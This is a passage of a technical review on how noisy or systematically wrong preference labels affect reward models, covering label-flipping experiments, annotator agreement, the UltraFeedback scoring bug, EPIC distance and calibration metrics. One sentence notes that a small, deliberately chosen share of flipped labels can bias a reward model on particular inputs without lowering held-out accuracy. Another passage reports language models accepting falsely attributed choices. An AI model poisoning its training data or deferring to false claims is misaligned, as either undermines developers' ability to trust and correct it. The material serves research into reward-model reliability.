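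Flipping the labels on hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures. For DeBERTa, the ranking change rate reached 40%, close to the 44% from assigning every label at random. Flipping the easy pairs gave 23%, slightly above the 20% from flipping the same share of labels at random.

This result is strange because an ideal reward model that could tell the flipped kind of pair from the rest would put 30% of pairs in the wrong order after either the hard or the easy flips. But the easy flips would do far more damage to its margins. Reversing all the labels moves the log-odds from 0.2 to −0.2 on a hard pair with a clean preference of 55%, and from 2.9 to −2.9 on an easy pair with a clean preference of 95%. DeBERTa instead changed its order on many more than 30% of pairs after the hard flips and on fewer than 30% after the easy ones.

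A partial explanation is that the network can't learn the flipped pairs separately from the rest. Clear-cut pairs may depend on features found throughout the dataset, such as whether a response is on topic, and the network would still learn those from the unflipped labels. That could explain why flipping easy pairs has a mild effect, but not why flipping near-ties disrupts the order of pairs that aren't close. The pattern appeared in both architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but generalizing from it would require knowing the mechanism.

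It also doesn't contradict Menon and colleagues' theorem about errors on near-ties, which requires a flip rate below one half for every pair. In this condition, the rate among hard pairs was 100%. Annotators who can't decide between two responses are closer to choosing at random than to always picking the worse one. Randomizing the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs would therefore be a more realistic test than reversing them all, and would reverse only about 15% of all labels.

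Some evidence also suggests that errors on strong preferences affect a language model's output more than errors on weak ones. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained language models directly on UltraFeedback preferences, adjusting the required margin to the strength of each preference. The variant trained equally on every preference had the highest held-out accuracy, about eight points above the nearest baseline. Another variant, trained more often on strong preferences, generated better responses than the first. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that gaining accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make a model's output worse.

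### Choosing responses with a corrupted reward model

Smaller margins and reordered pairs matter only if they lead to worse responses. To test whether they do, the HH-RLHF experiment used best-of-N sampling. The language model Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the clean reward model graded the picks.

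Choosing with the clean model raised this gold score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the reward model's choice was effectively no better than a random one. But every reward model's own score for its chosen responses kept rising with N.

Proxy scores rise with N because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32, even if the scores are random. This happens with any reward model that isn't constant, including a clean one, so a rising proxy score isn't evidence of improvement and doesn't show that flipped labels damaged the model.

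At 50% flips, where the gain disappears completely, accuracy is also at chance, and any developer who looked at it would discard the reward model. The paper's claim that standard accuracy cannot detect the failure is therefore wrong in this case.

Using the clean model as the judge limits the test further. That model cannot do badly when it chooses the responses, because its own scores are the standard. A second clean model trained with a different random seed would disagree with it on some choices and would presumably score below 0.335, even with no corrupted labels. The judge also agrees with the HH-RLHF labels on only about two thirds of pairs and slightly favors long responses. So the experiment measures how far label flips move a reward model away from its clean counterpart, not whether a reader would find the chosen responses worse.

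Flip rates between 10% and 30% matter most for this question because accuracy still looks respectable there. The gold gain also declined in this range, and the ranking change rates give a rough idea of how large a decline to expect. If the scores from two reward models follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the models order a random pair differently with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Choosing with the first model then improves scores under the second model by a fraction ρ of what choosing with the second would achieve.

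For DeBERTa, the ranking change rate is 11.3% at 10% flips and 20.4% at 30%, which corresponds to correlations of 0.94 and 0.80. Best-of-N should therefore lose about 6% of its gold gain at 10% flips and 20% at 30%. These estimates of the loss are probably too low, because the same calculation predicts that a fifth of the gain would remain at 50% flips, and none remained in the experiment. One likely reason is that 64 responses from a single language model are harder to tell apart than the pairs in the test set.

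Even so, the estimates are close to the chance-adjusted losses in accuracy, which were 5% and 26%. With 16.3% of labels flipped, DeBERTa had lost half its mean margin but, by these estimates, only about a tenth of its value for best-of-N, because uniformly smaller scores do not change which response ranks first. For selection, then, raw accuracy understates the harm from label corruption, while the mean margin overstates it. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty, where smaller margins do matter.

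### Noisy labels in other experiments

Both reward models in the HH-RLHF experiment were small by current standards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested label noise on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model was trained on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate the difference between two responses on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. The training loss differs from the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss because it includes learned boundaries between the levels.

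One set of runs used random ratings in place of some of the original ones. A random rating has the opposite sign from the original three times out of seven, so replacing a quarter of the ratings reverses only about 11% of the preferences.

| Ratings replaced at random | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences reversed | 0% | 11% | 21% | 32% | 43% |
| RewardBench average | 84.3 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 53.2 |
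| RewardBench gain over chance kept | 100% | 89% | 75% | 65% | 9% |
| RM-Bench average | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 45.2 |

Like DeBERTa's, the decline is slow at first and steep only near the end. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% random ratings matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average is 3.9 points lower. Results from their other noise condition suggest that a gap of that size may not mean much. In that condition, they moved ratings up or down by a single level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. The RewardBench average varied between 80.8 and 84.6 in those runs, with no clear relation to how many ratings they had moved.

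A reward model can score above chance on part of a benchmark without having learned anything about preferences. The model trained entirely on random ratings got 44.1% on RewardBench's harder chat questions, which is below chance, but 66.8% on its reasoning questions, where the model with half its ratings intact got only 61.9%. A model trained on random ratings still ranks responses by some feature, as DeBERTa did with length after training on coin flips, and that feature can happen to match the right answers in one part of a benchmark.

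The same runs are also mild evidence that reward models do not inevitably memorize wrong labels. When all ratings were random, the 8-billion-parameter model's fit to the training data barely improved over five passes, though it could presumably memorize several thousand ratings if it trained for long enough.

Aouad and colleagues, whose noisy labels fell mostly on close comparisons, studied how noise affects the value of additional data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached under best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192. Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it.

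The match to the predicted shape does not show how much the noise slowed learning, because the height and slope of the curve were free to vary in each fit. A reward model that gained half as much from every additional comparison could have matched equally well. The theorem for noisy labels allows for this, since its guaranteed gain includes a constant that depends on the noise. Taking the peak over all values of N also assumes that someone with access to the gold reward stops the selection at the best point. The experiment does show that reward models continue to learn from more data when a third of the labels are wrong, provided that the errors are mostly on close calls, which is a much milder corruption than reversing every hard pair.

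Wrong labels seem to do damage sooner when researchers measure the trained policy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training without a learned reward model. A program rewards the policy when its answer matches a reference answer, so a wrong reference directly rewards a wrong answer. The researchers found no safe level of noise. Accuracy was measurably lower with 20 to 30% wrong references, and it fell by 11.4% on AIME, a set of competition math problems, when all the references were wrong. With half of them wrong, every algorithm tested, including several designed as improvements, scored 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary training on clean data.

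## When the held-out labels share the fault

In the flipping experiments, the held-out pairs kept their original labels. A developer with a faulty annotation process usually has no held-out pairs free of the fault. The held-out set is normally a random slice of the dataset, so the same people labeled it through the same interface, and the same code processed it. Random errors in its labels lower the measured accuracy of any reward model that is better than chance. Systematic errors can raise it, because a model that has learned the errors is scored as correct when it repeats them.

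### Random errors pull accuracy toward 50%

Let a be a reward model's true accuracy. Suppose random errors reverse each held-out label with probability ε, whether or not the model orders that pair correctly. The model can match a label in two ways: both are right, or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

At ε = 0.2, a true accuracy of 75% is measured as 65%, and a perfect model scores only 80%. Differences between models are multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so two models with true accuracies of 75% and 70% score 65% and 62%. The better model still scores higher on average, but being equally sure that it is better takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many test pairs, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2.

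The HH-RLHF experiment with 56 reward models probably understated the drop in accuracy for this reason. If 24% (the higher estimate for HH-RLHF) of the test labels were wrong at random, the measured 4.5-point drop at 30% flips would correspond to a true drop of nearly 9 points. The drop as a share of the gain over chance would be unchanged, because errors in the test labels shrink both by the same proportion.

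Random errors are easier to notice when they affect the held-out labels too. The models trained with 30% of labels flipped scored above 61% on the original held-out labels. If the same share of held-out labels had been flipped, the models would have scored about 55%, low enough to worry most developers.

The formula overstates the effect when wrong labels cluster on hard pairs, because the model is already close to guessing on those pairs and reversing a label changes little. Suppose a model orders 80% of the easy pairs correctly and 60% of the hard ones, and a quarter of all pairs are hard. Its true accuracy is 75%. If 40% of the hard pairs have wrong labels and the easy pairs have none, a tenth of all labels are wrong, and the model's measured accuracy is 73%. The same number of errors spread evenly would lower it to 70%.

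The formula fits one set of real test labels well. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the HH-RLHF test set in which the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 suspected label errors among 8,535 pairs. Reversing 142 of those labels and dropping the other 49 pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model trained directly on the uncleaned preferences, from 68.45% to 69.18%, within a tenth of a point of what the formula gives for 142 random flips. On the 142 reversed pairs, Qwen agreed with the corrected label 69% of the time, about as often as on the rest of the test set, so it had not learned to repeat those errors. But the audit covers only errors that Gemini recognized, and AI models from other providers often disagreed with it. Models from at least two providers confirmed 118 of the errors, and models from all three confirmed only 38.

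### What annotator agreement reveals about errors

Developers rarely know ε, but they can estimate it from how often annotators agree. If two annotators make independent mistakes at rate ε, they agree with probability A = (1 − ε)² + ε². This rearranges to

1 − 2ε = √(2A − 1)

so the agreement rate gives the shrinkage factor directly.

Published agreement rates vary widely. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and Shen and colleagues cite 76% for summaries. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data with language models, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the source of the 56-model experiment, 50 online participants matched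 the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate | Highest possible accuracy | Reading for a true accuracy of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in *TaP* | 80% | 11% | 89% | 69% |
| Annotators of summaries | 76% | 14% | 86% | 68% |
| InstructGPT labelers | 73% | 16% | 84% | 67% |
| The same people after three days | 68% | 20% | 80% | 65% |
| Wu's participants and HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 33% | 67% | 59% |

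The last row cannot describe HH-RLHF as a whole, because with 33% random errors no model could be expected to score above 67%, and Qwen3.5-9B reached 68.45%. Wu's participants probably made more mistakes than the original annotators, or had harder pairs to judge. Similarly, the 39% of HH-RLHF labels that Pan and colleagues flagged with Cleanlab cannot all be random errors, because that would cap accuracy at 61%.

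The figure for repeated judgments is also rough. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent.

A larger problem is that the calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, and annotators often disagreed about which response was better. If people split evenly, neither label is wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no underlying preference when they answer, and that researchers can't yet tell those answers from the others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* deals with this by testing reward models only on pairs where people had called one response much better.

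High agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes either. In *TaP*, language models that labeled the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. The formula would put their error rate at about 5% at most, but it assumes independent mistakes, and language models may share biases. They agreed with people close to 80% of the time in general and 90% at best. That is reassuring for those samples, but people and models can also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

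### Errors that a reward model can learn

Suppose annotators pick the better of two responses unless one is much longer, in which case they pick the longer one. Out of 100 pairs, 40 contain a much longer response. The longer response is worse in half of those 40, so 20 labels are wrong. One reward model scores only quality and orders 75% of every kind of pair correctly. A second has learned the annotators' bias toward length, so it always prefers a much longer response, and it orders 75% of the remaining pairs correctly.

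| | Quality only | Quality and length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched, 60 pairs of similar length | 45 | 45 |
| Labels matched, 20 pairs where the longer response is better | 15 | 20 |
| Labels matched, 20 pairs where the longer response is worse | 5 | 20 |
| Held-out accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 75% | 65% |

Held-out accuracy is 20 points higher for the worse model, so a developer who used it to choose between the two would pick the one that rewards padding. Training also favors padding, because a model that predicts the annotators' habit has a lower loss. More pairs from the same annotators only make the habit easier to learn.

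A processing bug can have the same effect if it reverses the label on every pair of a recognizable kind. Suppose it reverses a fifth of the labels in both the training and the held-out data. A model that is right on 75% of all pairs then scores 65% on the held-out data, while a model that has learned the reversal scores 75% but is right on only 65% of pairs.

Labeling errors that depend on length don't always teach a reward model to prefer longer responses. Xu and colleagues note that long responses demand more of annotators and may lead to more mistakes. If those mistakes are equally likely to favor the longer or the shorter response, they make the labels on long responses noisier without biasing them toward length.

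Conflicting labels may push a reward model toward superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotators repeatedly encountered pairs that even trained people could not judge confidently. It also reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. One plausible reason is that opposite labels cancel out on content, leaving format as the most consistent difference between preferred and rejected responses.

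Tools that look for suspicious labels can miss systematic errors too. Cleanlab flags labels that are improbable under a model trained on the rest of the data, but if the errors are consistent, that model can learn to predict them. The low share of flagged labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 1.4%, is therefore stronger evidence that the labels are consistent than that they are correct. Flipping a small, deliberately chosen share of labels can also bias a reward model on particular inputs while leaving ordinary held-out accuracy intact.

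### Annotators who miss a swapped choice

An annotation interface could record some choices the wrong way around. Wu's study of 50 people suggests that annotators often would not notice, even if they saw the recorded choices.

Each participant compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better one in each. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response and asked for a written reason for choosing it. On four of these pages, the response was the one the participant had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants wrote a justification without objecting in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 participants did not comment on any of their four swaps.

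One participant had preferred an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which Wu cites, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. For moral opinions the figure was 67%.

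The 91% probably overstates how many people noticed nothing. A swap counted as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Nine people described the manipulation in the final questionnaire even though they had never objected to a swap. The page also showed only one response, and people who could see both side by side might have caught more swaps.

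The study does not measure how often real datasets contain swapped labels. Wu deliberately swapped the responses after the participants had chosen, a step that ordinary annotation tasks don't include. But the result does show that asking annotators to review or explain their recorded choices can't be relied on to expose a recording error. If the error follows a pattern, held-out pairs from the same interface won't expose it either.

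Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges of 200 HH-RLHF pairs. After each judgment, a friendly follow-up message attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33%. When the conversation contained the model's choice without its reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models that label datasets normally answer once, without a follow-up, so these figures aren't label error rates either.

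### The scoring bug in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets, shows how a processing fault can reach the labels. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the developers of the language model Zephyr turned these scores into preference pairs. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring response the winner and a randomly chosen one of the other three the loser.

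In November 2023 Argilla, which makes annotation software and maintains a curated version of the dataset, found that some very bad responses had very high scores. An Argilla developer reported the cause in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023). Responses that GPT-4 had given the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the dataset with a high score, often 10. Because the highest-scoring response was labeled as preferred, the bug tended to give that label to the worst response.

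Argilla's staff found the bug by sorting the winning responses by score and reading the ones at the top. Many of these had harshly negative critiques from GPT-4. In most such cases the score was exactly 10, according to the description of Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, a model trained on the revised data. One critique the developers discussed was that the response contained no output.

To find the remaining cases, they ran an automatic sentiment classifier over the critiques. About 1,800 examples combined a top score with a negative critique, and Argilla later estimated that about 2,000 examples, or 3% of the prompts, were problematic. Both figures count suspect examples, not pairs whose winner changed after a correction. They are also rough, since the classifier rated the complaint about missing output as 99% positive.

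Wu gives a much larger figure, writing that corrected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Argilla's account doesn't support this. The change of about 50% came from a new scoring rule, which replaced the overall score with the average of four ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This rule can change the winner even where the bug had no effect, for instance when two good responses have similar scores. A new winner among four responses also doesn't mean the old pair was in the wrong order.

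The revised data made little difference to benchmark results. Notus, which differed from Zephyr only in its preference data, won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. These differences reflect both the bug and the new rule, so they don't isolate the harm from the bug.

Held-out accuracy would have been a poor way to find this fault. If 3% of the pairs were reversed in both the training and held-out data, those pairs could change accuracy by at most three percentage points, and they would raise the accuracy of a reward model that had learned to score the useless responses higher.

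### Rewards that look right only on familiar data

Research on robots had already shown that a learned reward can fit its test data closely and still fail when a policy optimizes it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on comparisons between simulated robot runs. They labeled the comparisons using a known true reward, so they could check the result exactly.

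High test accuracy did not ensure a good policy even when the labels were error-free. In a task where a robot arm feeds a person, the learned reward ordered 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backward usually meant moving it closer. The network learned to reward the backward movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

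Noisy labels led to worse policies without lowering test accuracy much. The researchers simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator, including one that reversed 10% of labels at random and one that chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made less than 3% of the labels wrong. With the Bradley–Terry annotator, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the trained policies did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

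To see where the learned rewards went wrong, Tien and colleagues used Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020). EPIC compares two reward functions in two steps, without training a policy.

The first step removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. A designer can add a bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever a robot moves from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any measure of how promising a situation is and γ is the discount on future rewards. This is called reward shaping, and it changes the reward at every step but not the best policy. EPIC converts both reward functions to a standard form in which such bonuses disappear. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of situations and turns it into a distance:

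D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the distance.

The result depends on which situations the comparison includes. For the feeding task, the researchers measured the learned reward's distance from the true reward twice, once on the reward-learning data and once on the situations that arose when a policy optimized the learned reward.

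| EPIC distance to the true reward | Noisy labels | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| On the reward-learning data | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| On data from policy optimization | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on familiar data but further from it in the regions optimization reached. A random held-out split contains only familiar data, so it would have favored the wrong reward.

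These differences are small, however. All four distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97, and they are averages over three runs of one task. A comparison of network sizes in the same paper shows the pattern more strongly. On the familiar data, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller one, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233. On the data from policy optimization, it was farther away, with a distance of 0.707 against 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means that its scores there had essentially no correlation with the true reward.

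EPIC also has weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much worse a policy optimized for one can do under the other, and found that it predicted policy performance in their experiments. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's standardizing step evaluates a learned reward on inputs outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible policies.

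## Why calibration error can improve as labels get worse

The Bradley–Terry formula converts reward margins into probabilities, which a developer can compare with the labels. A reward model is well calibrated if the two match. Among comparisons where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, for example, the first response should win about 70%. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, calibration improved by the standard measure. This is surprising because wrong training labels shrink margins, so a calibration check seems likely to catch what accuracy misses.

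### Computing the expected calibration error

That measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the comparisons into bins by predicted probability. In each bin k, take the average prediction p_k and the share o_k of comparisons that the first response won. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons n_k out of the total n:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |o_k − p_k|

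Suppose a reward model makes these predictions on 100 test pairs, where the favored response is the one it scores higher.

| Probability given to the favored response | Pairs | Favored response won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.06.

This calculation is easy to get wrong because preference datasets store each pair as a winner and a loser. If the winner always comes first, the first response wins 100% of the comparisons in every bin, and a well-calibrated prediction of 70% counts as a 30-point error. Calculated this way, the model in the table would have an ECE of 0.39. Shen and colleagues point out that only a perfect model that is always certain could reach zero.

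They enter every pair twice, once with the winner first and once with the loser first. The 95% bin then holds the 30 pairs with the favored response first, of which 24 are wins. A 5% bin holds the same pairs reversed, with 6 wins. Both bins have a gap of 15 points, so the ECE is again 0.06. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also uses both orders. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) kept the preferred item in the same position throughout, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

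### How label noise offsets overconfidence

Shen and colleagues applied the two-order method to reward models trained on UltraFeedback, using test pairs from RewardBench. The ECE fell from 0.183 with the original training labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but here the direction is fairly clear. Flipped labels pull predictions toward 50%. That would have increased the calibration error of an underconfident model, so the model trained on the original labels was almost certainly overconfident. Such overconfidence is common. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) says that language models are often well calibrated after pretraining but become less so during fine-tuning, when they train on a small dataset for several passes.

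A worse model can get a better ECE, as a constructed example shows. A reward model trained on clean labels orders 75% of test pairs correctly. Its margins are always 3 points wide, so it gives its favored response a 95% chance of being preferred, and its ECE is 0.20. A model trained on noisy labels orders only 65% of pairs correctly. Its margins are always 0.2 points wide, so it gives its favored response a 55% chance. Its ECE is only 0.10, even though its accuracy is 15 points above guessing instead of 25.

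Label noise lowers ECE only until it has cancelled the model's overconfidence. More noise then makes the model underconfident, and ECE rises again. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows this reversal in a text classifier trained on 2,818 examples, some with randomly replaced labels.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
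| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

ECE is slightly lower with 10% wrong labels than with none, but the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident. These results come from a classifier rather than a reward model, with only one training run per noise level. The training code also adjusted the model's confidence using some of the corrupted labels, which probably accounts for part of the underconfidence. Still, the table suggests that whether ECE rises or falls depends on how overconfident the model was initially. The signed gap in the third column is more informative and requires no extra computation.

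In the extreme case, a reward model gives every response the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. When each pair is entered in both orders, exactly half of the comparisons are wins, so the model has an ECE of zero even though it is useless. Shen and colleagues mention this weakness, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that score individual reasoning steps, makes the same objection to binned measures in general.

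### Calibrated to which labels

Shen and colleagues' test labels came from outside the corrupted dataset, but a developer who computes ECE on an ordinary held-out split checks predictions against labels with the same errors as the training data.

If preference labels are flipped at random with probability ε in both the training and held-out data, an ideal reward model learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. It is perfectly calibrated to the held-out labels but underconfident about what people actually prefer. At ε = 0.3, it predicts 66% for a 90% preference, which is 24 points too low. A model that correctly predicted 90% would have a 24-point calibration error on the held-out split.

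Underconfidence of this kind can be fairly harmless. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a method that lets a language model judge pairs of responses and abstain when it is unsure. The method is meant to keep errors below 10% of the judgments the model does make. The researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels used to set the cutoff for abstaining, but left the test labels clean. Errors stayed below 10% at every noise level because the apparent mistakes made the method abstain more often. With 20% of the labels flipped, many configurations made hardly any judgments.

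Systematic label errors have the opposite effect. The reward model that learned its annotators' bias toward length matched 85% of held-out labels but ordered only 65% of pairs correctly. If its average confidence were 85%, it would look well calibrated on the held-out split but be overconfident by 20 percentage points. An abstention rule tuned on such labels would let through too many mistakes.

### What rescaling can repair

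Developers can correct average confidence after training by dividing all scores by one positive number T, called the temperature. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a value below 1 raises it. Developers usually choose T to minimize the log loss, the average of −log σ(margin/T), on held-out pairs.

In the constructed example, a temperature of 2.7 lowers the clean-label model's confidence from 95% to 75%, and a temperature of 0.32 raises the noisy-label model's confidence from 55% to 65%. Both models then have an ECE of zero. But rescaling doesn't reorder any responses, so accuracy stays at 75% and 65%, and the ranking errors caused by label noise remain.

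The fitted temperature also depends on the labels. If random errors reversed 30% of the held-out labels, the clean-label model would appear to be right on 60% of pairs instead of 75%. Fitting the temperature to those labels would then reduce the model's confidence to 60%, 15 points too low.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Unlike ECE, it also depends on how well the predictions separate likely winners from likely losers. Berta and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973) a way of splitting it into three parts:

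Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p_k − o_k)² over all comparisons. Like ECE, it measures miscalibration, but it uses squared gaps. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average of (o_k − 1/2)², where 1/2 is the overall share of wins when every pair appears in both orders. It is high if the predictions pick out groups of comparisons that nearly always go one way. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is always 0.25 when every pair appears in both orders. The split is exact if all predictions within each bin are equal.

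Two reward models can have the same accuracy and the same ECE but different resolution. Suppose one gives its favored response a 75% chance on every pair and is right 75% of the time. The other gives its favored response a 95% chance on half of the pairs and a 55% chance on the rest, and is right 95% of the time on the first half and 55% on the second.

| | Same confidence on every pair | Confidence varies |
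|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.1025 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1475 |
| Log loss | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The model with varying confidence is more useful because a developer can tell which of its judgments to trust. Keeping only the more confident half raises accuracy to 95%. A developer can't filter the other model's judgments this way because they all have the same confidence.

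The same split shows what happened to the model trained on noisy labels.

| | Clean training labels | Noisy training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| Brier score | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| Log loss | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Log loss after fitting a temperature | 0.56 | 0.65 |

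Resolution fell by nearly two thirds. The Brier score got only slightly worse, because better calibration made up for most of that loss.

Before rescaling, the noisy-label model also has the lower log loss. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the clean-label model incurs a loss of 3.05 on each wrong pair, so its average loss is higher than that of guessing (0.69). After each model gets its own best temperature, the clean-label model has the lower log loss.

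Berta and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for choosing when to stop training. They split any loss of this type into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the predictions would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In their experiments on image and tabular data, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times. A network could become more overconfident while still getting better at telling the classes apart. They estimate refinement error as the log loss after fitting a temperature, which adds only one parameter and needs no bins.

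Avoiding bins matters for reward models trained on noisy labels. If all the predictions lie between 45% and 55%, they fall into only two of ten equally wide bins. The calculation then treats predictions of 51% and 55% as the same, which makes resolution look lower than it is.

These measures respond to different kinds of damage. In the ideal case, where random flips compress the probabilities without changing their order, resolution on clean test labels would not fall, because each original probability would still map to a distinct compressed one. A real drop in resolution therefore means the model has lost information about which response is better. Log loss without rescaling is also affected by compressed margins, though overconfidence in the clean model can hide this effect. Fitting a temperature before computing log loss removes most of the compression but not all, because flips shrink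 large margins proportionally more than small ones.

These measures all require test labels that the developer trusts. Random flips at rate ε multiply the measured resolution by (1 − 2ε)², so a flip rate of 30% would reduce the two models' resolutions from 0.063 and 0.023 to 0.010 and 0.004. The order stays the same, but the difference is much harder to detect. Systematic errors in the test labels can even reverse the order, because a model that repeats the errors scores better on every one of these measures.

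### The case for calibration

Good calibration is valuable when a developer uses the model's probabilities directly. *RewardUQ* mentions two such uses, choosing which pairs to send to annotators and penalizing uncertain rewards during training. Both can go wrong if the model makes high-confidence mistakes, so *RewardUQ* counts these separately from low-confidence ones.

Some newer training methods aim to improve calibration and accuracy together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each possible rating of a response instead of a single score. The paper reports that this model is 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models, and argues that learning a distribution also makes the scores better calibrated.

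Afsharrad and colleagues report that training on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", greatly reduced confident mistakes. On RewardBench, a standard Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs. It scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.8 points, which corresponds to a 98% predicted chance that the worse response is the better one. Some errors were as large as 20 points. The model trained on graded preferences misranked 282 pairs, by an average of 0.5 points and never by more than about 2.5.

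The 87% drop in the size of the errors is hard to interpret. The graded method learns cutoffs between the preference levels and penalizes large cutoffs, because otherwise cutoffs and rewards can grow without limit. This penalty also limits the scale of the rewards, so correct margins are probably smaller too. A reward model trained on random labels would also make few large-margin errors, because it would have few large margins. Comparing log loss after fitting a temperature to each model could separate better judgment from a smaller scale. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but held-out accuracy would also have shown it.

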